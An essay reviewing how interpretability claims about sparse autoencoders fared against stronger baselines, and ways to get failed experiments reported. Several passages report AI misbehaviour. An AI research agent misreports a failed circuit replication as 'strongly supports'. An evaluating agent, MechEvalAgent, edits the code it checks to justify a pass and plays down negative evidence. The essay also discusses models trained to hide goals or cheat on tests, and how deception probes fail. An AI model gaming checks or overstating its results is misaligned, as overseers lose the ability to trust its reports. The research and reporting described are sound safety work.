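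Neurons scored 71 to 73 across the two layers the paper reports in detail. OpenAI's SAE scored 73 at one layer and 70 at the other, while the other three SAEs scored between 39 and 64. The best SAE roughly tied with neurons, so it is too strong to say that neurons beat SAE latents. A method that learned directions for this purpose from labelled examples scored 94 to 96, so the model did store the two facts in a way that allows them to be separated.

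But matching neurons is only weak evidence in favor of SAEs. The neuron method got about 97% of the country answers right and fewer than half of the continent answers, whichever fact it was meant to change. It swapped nearly 90% of the neurons to change the country and about 12% to change the continent, so it seems to have got one of the two answers right by swapping almost everything or very little, without really separating the facts.

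The early negative result has held up well in a larger version of this test, included in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. The larger version uses two newer models and adds a city's main language as a third fact. Averaged over layers, neurons did better than SAE latents on all six combinations of model and fact, but only by one to four points. At the best layer for each method, SAEs were one point ahead on two of the six.

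A competition was based on the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods for finding concepts in more complicated forms than single directions. SAEs may therefore have been designed to find the wrong kind of structure.

### Detecting deception

Linear probes have beaten SAEs in most comparisons, but they have also done poorly in later tests. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes how the team compared ordinary linear probes, differences in means and SAE probes on unfamiliar cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The linear probes were best at distinguishing deceptive answers from unrelated conversations.

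One of Apollo's training sets consisted of true facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. A probe could do well on such data by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shortcut in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer factual questions, such as whether the Moon landing was real, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would deny the truth, like a conspiracy theorist.

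The probe trained on those facts separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.862. The researchers then placed both answers after the conspiracy theorist's instructions, so that the instructions no longer revealed the label. The AUC fell to 0.438, worse than guessing. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false answer followed it, and the probe scored 0.170. The probe seems to have detected whether an answer followed instructions rather than whether it was honest.

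Another Apollo probe, trained on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie, fell only from 0.941 to 0.819. Results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues include false statements the model makes while openly playing a part, which isn't quite what Apollo set out to detect. Their own probe, trained on data designed to remove these shortcuts, scored 0.976 with the shared instructions. The method may therefore be sound if the training data are good enough, although the researchers expect that other shortcuts remain.

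Earlier studies suggested that ordinary linear probes are best for detecting a behaviour, while differences in means are best for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio tested this on one small model and found that the pattern held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but reversed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A researcher who studied only deception could have honestly reported that the pattern applies more widely than it does.

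Probes also need a baseline that doesn't use interpretability. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) finds that asking a model to classify its own answer detects lies well. In that comparison, the main advantage of probes is that they are fast and need little compute.

### Removing bias from classifiers

Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work too. This didn't contradict their finding that SHIFT worked, but it made the finding less important.

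Marks still values SHIFT because he knows of only one other technique that needs no labelled examples separating gender from profession. Another participant doubted that such examples would be missing in practice, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could presumably collect them instead. A better test of SHIFT would be a task where the unwanted concept isn't tied to particular words, because deleting words should no longer work there.

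### Auditing a model for hidden goals

In 2025, Marks and other researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had looked useful for the task, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was also a good baseline. Marks took this mainly as evidence that people can learn more from training data without interpretability tools than he had realised.

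One model and four teams can't show which tools are generally best. AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI agent chat with each model and use one extra tool at a time. The agent could make ten guesses at the end, and it succeeded if any was right. They ran 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool, more than 11,000 in total.

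The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text. The second- and third-best tools also worked through prompts rather than activations. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

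SAEs did help substantially on one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent detected the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. A paper about this model alone could have accurately reported an eightfold improvement. But three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, and the team had used this model and 11 others while developing its tools.

The benchmark also tests how well the agent uses each tool. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the SAE found latents related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable agent might use SAEs better. The hidden behaviours were artificial, and the main results come from versions of a single model.

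### How the claims changed

| Use | Early result | Later or stronger comparison | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | Farrell and colleagues: SAEs did similar or more collateral damage than retraining | New SAE methods, including one that claims success | Unsettled |
| Telling facts apart | Chaudhary and Geiger: best SAE 70 to 73, neurons 71 to 73 | *MIB*: SAEs one to four points behind neurons on average | No advantage for SAEs |
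| Detecting deception | Apollo: linear probes did best overall | von Klinski and colleagues: one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 | Useful but unreliable; training data matter greatly |
| Removing bias from classifiers | Marks and colleagues: SHIFT reduced reliance on gender | Deleting gendered words did well | Needs a harder task |
| Auditing for hidden goals | Three of four teams found the objective | AuditBench: 58.0% with the best prompting tool, little benefit from SAEs | Prompting tools ahead |

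None of these comparisons uncovered a hidden failure. The early results on bias and auditing looked less impressive against better baselines, and a shortcut in the training data explains much of the problems with deception probes. The early tests of unlearning and of telling facts apart were already unfavourable.

This pattern favours the explanation based on weak tests, but less strongly than it seems to. Researchers can expose a weak baseline later by publishing a stronger one, whereas an unreported test usually leaves no evidence to find. Counting the known causes of reversals will therefore understate the role of hidden failures.

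### Proxy metrics and steering

Readers can also overestimate a tool when researchers report convenient scores and never run a downstream test. The researchers haven't hidden any results, but readers may assume that a better score means a more useful tool. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, presented at ICLR 2026, tests this assumption for steering.

The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on automated interpretability and on steering, then compared the SAEs two at a time. For each pair, they checked whether the more interpretable SAE also steered better. Leaving aside ties, the measure they used is

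τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of the 4,005 pairs. Interpretability would therefore be a poor way to choose between two SAEs, though better than guessing.

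The relationship between interpretability and steering generally weakened as more latents were active. Among the 15 SAEs with the fewest active latents, τ was 0.54, so a team that tested only those could have concluded that interpretability predicts steering fairly well. Among SAEs with about 520 active latents, τ was −0.22. Both figures are uncertain because each group contained so few SAEs.

The overall relationship disappeared when the researchers kept only the latents best suited to steering. To find them, they measured the model's confidence by

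C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens and pⱼ is the probability of each. They chose the latents that changed C most when turned up. For someone who selects latents this way, an SAE's interpretability score is practically no guide to how well it will steer.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a related problem with individual latents. Researchers often pick a latent because its activity correlates with a behaviour, then change the latent to influence that behaviour. When Guo and colleagues switched off single latents, predictions based on a linear probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of the cases where there was an effect, which is worse than chance. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the latent, were right in 91% to 97%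 of those cases.

### The return to individual neurons

Researchers built SAEs partly because they thought individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be useful. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

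Anthropic's finding is compatible with older examples of neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of text, since a neuron could have different uses on different occasions. It may also help explain why SAEs had difficulty outperforming neurons at telling facts apart, but the link is uncertain because "neuron" can refer to different parts of a network.

Neither finding is evidence of publication bias, because neither shows that earlier teams got good results from neurons and left them out. Researchers can share a mistaken assumption without hiding evidence against it.

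### A possible bias towards failures

Once doubts about SAEs became common, failures may have become easier to publish than successes. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga describes being told that SAEs don't work and calls this an overcorrection, even though SAEs had not helped with agarriga's own research. But this is only an impression of what researchers believe, and agarriga gives no evidence about which papers get published.

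This possibility is worth taking seriously because researchers can use the faults they find in older tools to justify a new one. The study of lie detectors introduced a probe that did better than earlier ones, and the ICLR study introduced a better way to choose latents. Their criticisms may be correct, but a team that found nothing wrong with the older tools would have had less to report.

Weak baselines can also make SAEs look worse than they are when the SAE is the baseline. When SAEs were new, their supporters had reason to tune them carefully and little reason to tune the alternatives. Researchers who now use an SAE as a baseline have the opposite incentive. After AxBench, other researchers got much better steering from the same kind of SAE, which shows how much the details can matter. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into tuning the baselines, which now applies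 to SAEs too.

The publication dates don't show a clear switch from one bias to the other. Chaudhary and Geiger published their negative result in September 2024, and Farrell and colleagues followed in October, when enthusiasm for SAEs was still high. Positive papers on steering and unlearning have continued to appear since DeepMind's report. Even a sharp rise in the share of negative papers could just mean that researchers had learned more about what SAEs can't do.

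Large comparisons that report every combination are less vulnerable to either bias. AuditBench, for example, reports both the model on which SAEs helped the agent succeed eight times as often and the many others on which they made little difference.

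## Ways to get failures reported, and their limits

AuditBench reports every combination because its designers set out to fill in a complete table. Most failures come from ordinary projects, where somebody has to decide afterwards that a disappointing result is worth writing up. People who want more of these reports have tried to provide places to publish them, to make checking other people's work a dedicated job, and to get researchers to commit to reporting results before they know them.

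### Somewhere to publish

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that reviewers tend to rate a new method by how well it performs on selected problems, which gives researchers the wrong incentives. They call on the field to normalize publishing negative results.

A year later, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made a more specific proposal in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Conferences sometimes accept and even highlight flawed papers, but they have no robust process for correcting the record. A dedicated track would give critics a prestigious place to publish. The proposal includes a sample submission that criticises a paper chosen for a talk at ICLR 2025.

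A track for refutations would help correct errors in published papers, but it would not help a team report that its own method had failed before anyone made a claim about it. It could also create a bias by making published work look less reliable than it is, because a researcher who confirmed a famous result would have no refutation to submit.

The BlackboxNLP workshop avoided this problem by inviting checks regardless of how they turn out. Its *Call for Papers* for the October 2026 meeting announced a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. It encouraged authors to add random baselines, report effect sizes and test other models and datasets. For an accompanying challenge, the workshop suggested strengthening a paper's baselines or removing parts of a method to see which matter, and said it welcomed negative results.

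The poetry study by Jacopin began as a submission to this track and changed a good deal in response to the reviewers' comments. One reviewer objected that an intervention on the last token acts directly on the next word, so any intervention might have its largest effect there. Jacopin tested this by injecting random latents. On Gemma, all ten made their associated word more likely at the last token and nowhere else, as did nine of ten on Llama and six of ten on a Qwen model. A spike at the last token is therefore weak evidence of planning. The size of the spike was more specific to the latent Jacopin had chosen, which raised its word's probability to 0.48 on Gemma, while the most effective random latent raised its word's probability to about four in a million.

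A reviewer also asked how small an effect the whole-line experiment could have detected. The author did the larger rerun in response and found that the injected word was landing at the start of the line. In this case, specialist reviewers made a negative result much more informative. But one author's experience can't show whether the track brought in many failures that would otherwise have gone unreported.

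An older reproducibility track, run since 2020 at the recommender systems conference RecSys, shows how hard it is to accommodate plain repetition. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), the track at first accepted only work by people other than the original authors, then broadened its scope, and in 2026 narrowed it again. The organisers now stress that a reproduction must offer new empirical insights beyond rerunning the experiment. This requirement probably makes the papers more interesting, but someone who reran an experiment and got a different number may still have too little to submit.

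A planned journal for AI alignment research will do less for failed experiments, at least initially. Its founders intend to pay reviewers and have them write a short guide to each accepted paper, including its caveats. They are starting with mainly theoretical work and don't yet plan to take replications of empirical studies. A reader suggested accepting papers based on their experimental design, but one of the organisers called this a low priority, expecting theoretical topics to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does. That is a fair answer for theory, and the editorial board could still decide otherwise, but a team with a failed SAE experiment will need to publish it elsewhere.

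### People who replicate for a living

Second Look Research, an organisation that repeats AI safety experiments, ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. Many of its most interesting results came from trying old experiments on newer models. For example, it found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5.

The fellows often had to deal with incomplete code, or with settings that differed from the paper's. Once they had a working version, repeating the experiment on another model took little more than a single command. The organisation estimates that a rerun costs between nothing and $5,000, depending on the paper. It planned to test the idea in the autumn with one part-time undergraduate, who would run a set of experiments overnight whenever a new model came out.

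If the undergraduate finds nothing unexpected, the organisation intends to post that on its website. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because nobody has to decide whether a null result is interesting enough to report. Someone still has to write it up, though. The organisation says that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering, and that the work is unlikely to lead to a full publication, so established researchers have better things to do.

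Most of its examples concern model behaviour, and few involve interpretability tools. Behavioural tests can also become less reliable over time. A commenter pointed out that newer models were trained on some of the papers and may recognise a reused fictional scenario as a possible test.

Individuals without institutional backing also publish failed replications. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, a forum post, describes an attempt to repeat an Anthropic study in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. The Llama model did not do so in any of 400 trials. If the trials were independent, a true success rate above about 0.75% would be unlikely, so the null result is informative for that model and procedure. The post tentatively attributes the difference to how Anthropic trains its models, but a single comparison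 can't separate the effect of training from that of model size.

Someone who reads only the original study may never see that post. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for comments, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments to solve this problem. Researchers already exchange such material, but it is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. The paper's main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a small network had learned a mathematical operation. A third paper was needed to show that both accounts were partly right and that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare.

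On the proposed platform, each experiment would have its own page with code and evidence, and other people could continue work that the original team dropped. The site would record who contributed what, so researchers could show employers a portfolio of replications and failed attempts. It would also track which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone disproved an assumption, the site would mark the claims built on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims.

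The credit system addresses one reason failures go unreported, but it works only if employers value the portfolio, and they have no reason to until many people use the site. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. They describe it as an extension of LessWrong, which already has readers, so it might be easier to start by adding some of these features to an existing forum.

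### AI agents that rerun studies

Peer reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system that runs the code. It is based on the coding agent Claude Code and works through a checklist that includes whether the code runs, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether a finding carries over to a new model.

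The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were existing projects by humans, and an AI research agent had produced the other 20, half of them replications of published studies and half attempts at open questions. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed. When the team stopped it from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

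In one project, the AI research agent tried to replicate a well-known study of how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It proposed a circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the circuit preserved. A perfect circuit would score 100%, but this one scored −4.2%, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion. The human expert also objected to this report, but only in general terms.

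Another report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the agent had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset and got 0.72. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. The smaller sample made the result look worse here, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this figure overstates the problem. A project failed a check if any of three runs failed it, and the checks included minor faults such as repetitive code. The human experts who gave the system's evaluations high marks were three of the paper's own authors, and only one was assigned to each project, so their marks should be treated with some caution.

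The checker can also be too lenient. In early runs, it sometimes edited the code it was evaluating to justify a pass, or played down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues report that stricter instructions nearly eliminated this behavior, but even occasional leniency is a problem in a tool meant to catch excessive optimism.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a test that gives an AI system only the central claim of a paper, without the paper or its code, and asks for a new experiment. The test covers 16 recent interpretability papers, and part of the grade depends on whether the system intervened on the model when the claim was causal. A success would be strong support for the claim, because the new experiment wouldn't inherit the original's mistakes. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the system might have designed a bad experiment.

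Either approach can find selective reporting within a released project, but not projects that were never released. Releasing materials also attracts criticism. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which examines how five published papers report their results, notes that earlier results could be re-examined only because both research groups had released their materials, and that this should count in their favour. If critics don't give credit for this, a team with doubtful results will be safest sharing nothing.

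### Committing before the result

Registered reports are the most direct remedy for publication bias, because the journal decides whether to publish a study before the results are known. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so reviewers can demand a better baseline while it is still easy to add one. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided a second round of review confirms that the researchers carried it out properly. In psychology, registered reports contain positive results far less often than ordinary papers do.

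Google DeepMind's test of harmful-intent probes would have suited this format. The team had a clear prediction about unfamiliar prompts, and a reviewer might have asked beforehand what would happen if the linear probe were nearly perfect. But much interpretability research begins without a hypothesis, when somebody looks through latents to see what is there. Even when researchers have one, an experiment on a small open model may take two days, and few people will wait months for permission to run it.

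Researchers can commit themselves with less effort by writing down their predictions in advance. For its final experiment, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* recorded its predictions and a decision rule in a log before anyone examined the data. The experiment tested whether a null result in a smaller model reflected a real difference between models or too little statistical power.

Jacopin also registered criteria in advance, and two of them were badly chosen. One was the rhyme count that rewarded lines for merely repeating the injected word. The other required that random latents never raise the target word's probability more than tenfold. On two of three models, random latents raised it by up to 200 times, but only because the word was so improbable initially. Its probability stayed below 0.0001 in all 60 random trials. Jacopin replaced the tenfold limit with a limit on the probability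 itself and disclosed the change.

Flawed criteria like these are likely in a field that is still working out how to measure things, which is a reason to let researchers depart from a plan openly. Readers of the poetry study can at least compare both versions. But a private log does not address the file drawer problem, because the researcher has committed to an analysis but not to publishing the result, and can still abandon the project. A public, dated plan would leave a record that others could follow up.

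Outsiders can also commit to predictions in advance. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. By Casper's count, the paper did the three things Casper had thought more likely than not, and none of the other seven. For instance, it offered a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but did not show that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

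Casper nevertheless concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations, using this score:

score = Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability Casper gave to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't. The total was −0.74. Since three predictions came true, the ten probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which is the number Casper expected to come true. One more would have made the total positive, so the score is weak evidence that the paper underperformed. The list of predictions is more useful, because Casper named the missing comparisons before anyone could say they had never mattered. But it can't show whether Anthropic ran those comparisons and left them out or never ran them.

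### Reporting how often a method works

A team that won't write a separate paper about its failures can still report how many there were. In the earlier example with invented numbers, including the five unreported failures turned strong evidence for a method into slight evidence against it. Readers could have worked this out from one sentence saying that the method worked in three of eight tests.

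Anthropic did something like this in its study of rhyme planning. As Jacopin recounts, it reported finding latents for the planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. Either its transcoder had missed some concepts or the model doesn't always plan. This figure helps anyone attempting a replication. If another model planned just as often and the tools worked equally well, a researcher who looked at one poem would find nothing about half the time, but one who looked at five would find nothing in all five only about 3% of the time.

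A success rate means little if the team can choose which attempts to count. Suppose researchers try 60 prompts, treat the first 40 as practice, and succeed on 14 of the last 20. They could report 70%, but if none of the practice prompts worked, the rate over all 60 was 23%. Drawing the test cases at random and counting all of them prevents this. Anthropic's test of injected rhymes, for example, used a random sample of poems.

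The settings matter as much as the prompts. On one small Qwen model, Jacopin swapped the injected latent for another that also seemed suitable, and the largest increase in the target word's probability rose from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, but the probability was still only 0.009, so the word would almost never have appeared. The best steering strength also varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups, and Anthropic's study didn't report the strength it used. A paper that reports only one latent, one strength and one impressive ratio leaves out most of what readers need to judge how easily the method works.

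### Too many failures, and too few readers

If failures were easy to publish, the informative ones could become hard to find. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* accepts this objection and says that a large number of careless reports might be worse than the current lack of reports. It proposes labelling each failure as a faulty experiment, a sound experiment with a negative outcome, or a case where nobody can tell which. Faulty experiments would be worth reporting only when the mistake is common enough for others to repeat it.

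The labels would be hard to apply in interpretability. AxBench was a large and careful study, but researchers still disagree about how much of its result was due to the SAEs and how much to the choice of latents. Many smaller failures would end up in the uncertain category. Reports of them might still be useful if each gave the model, layer, baseline and number of attempts, because readers could then look for patterns across reports.

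The other worry is that few people will read reports of failure. The same paper argues that a language model can search thousands of dull reports and find the one that matters to a new project. Some evidence from chemistry suggests that machines can learn from such records. Researchers improved a model's predictions by including failed reactions in its training data. But chemical reactions are much easier to describe in a standard form than interpretability experiments are.

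The paper has not tested its argument, but it proposes a way to do so. Language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials after being given related successes, related failures, or both. The hypothesis is that successes alone would make the predictions worse, and that failures would help most when they were sorted by cause. A similar test for interpretability could ask models to predict whether an SAE will beat a probe on a new task, but it would need a collection of failures that doesn't yet exist.

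Better search doesn't help with experiments that nobody describes. The paper cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation in which researchers wrote up only about a third of the null results. AI research agents may reduce the work of writing up results, because they produce plans and logs as they go, and Bai and colleagues already use these to check what an agent did. A team could release the logs of an abandoned project with a short summary. Somebody would still have to check the summary, since the agents Bai and colleagues studied tended to report success on weak evidence. That person would get little credit unless the people who hire researchers began to count such work.
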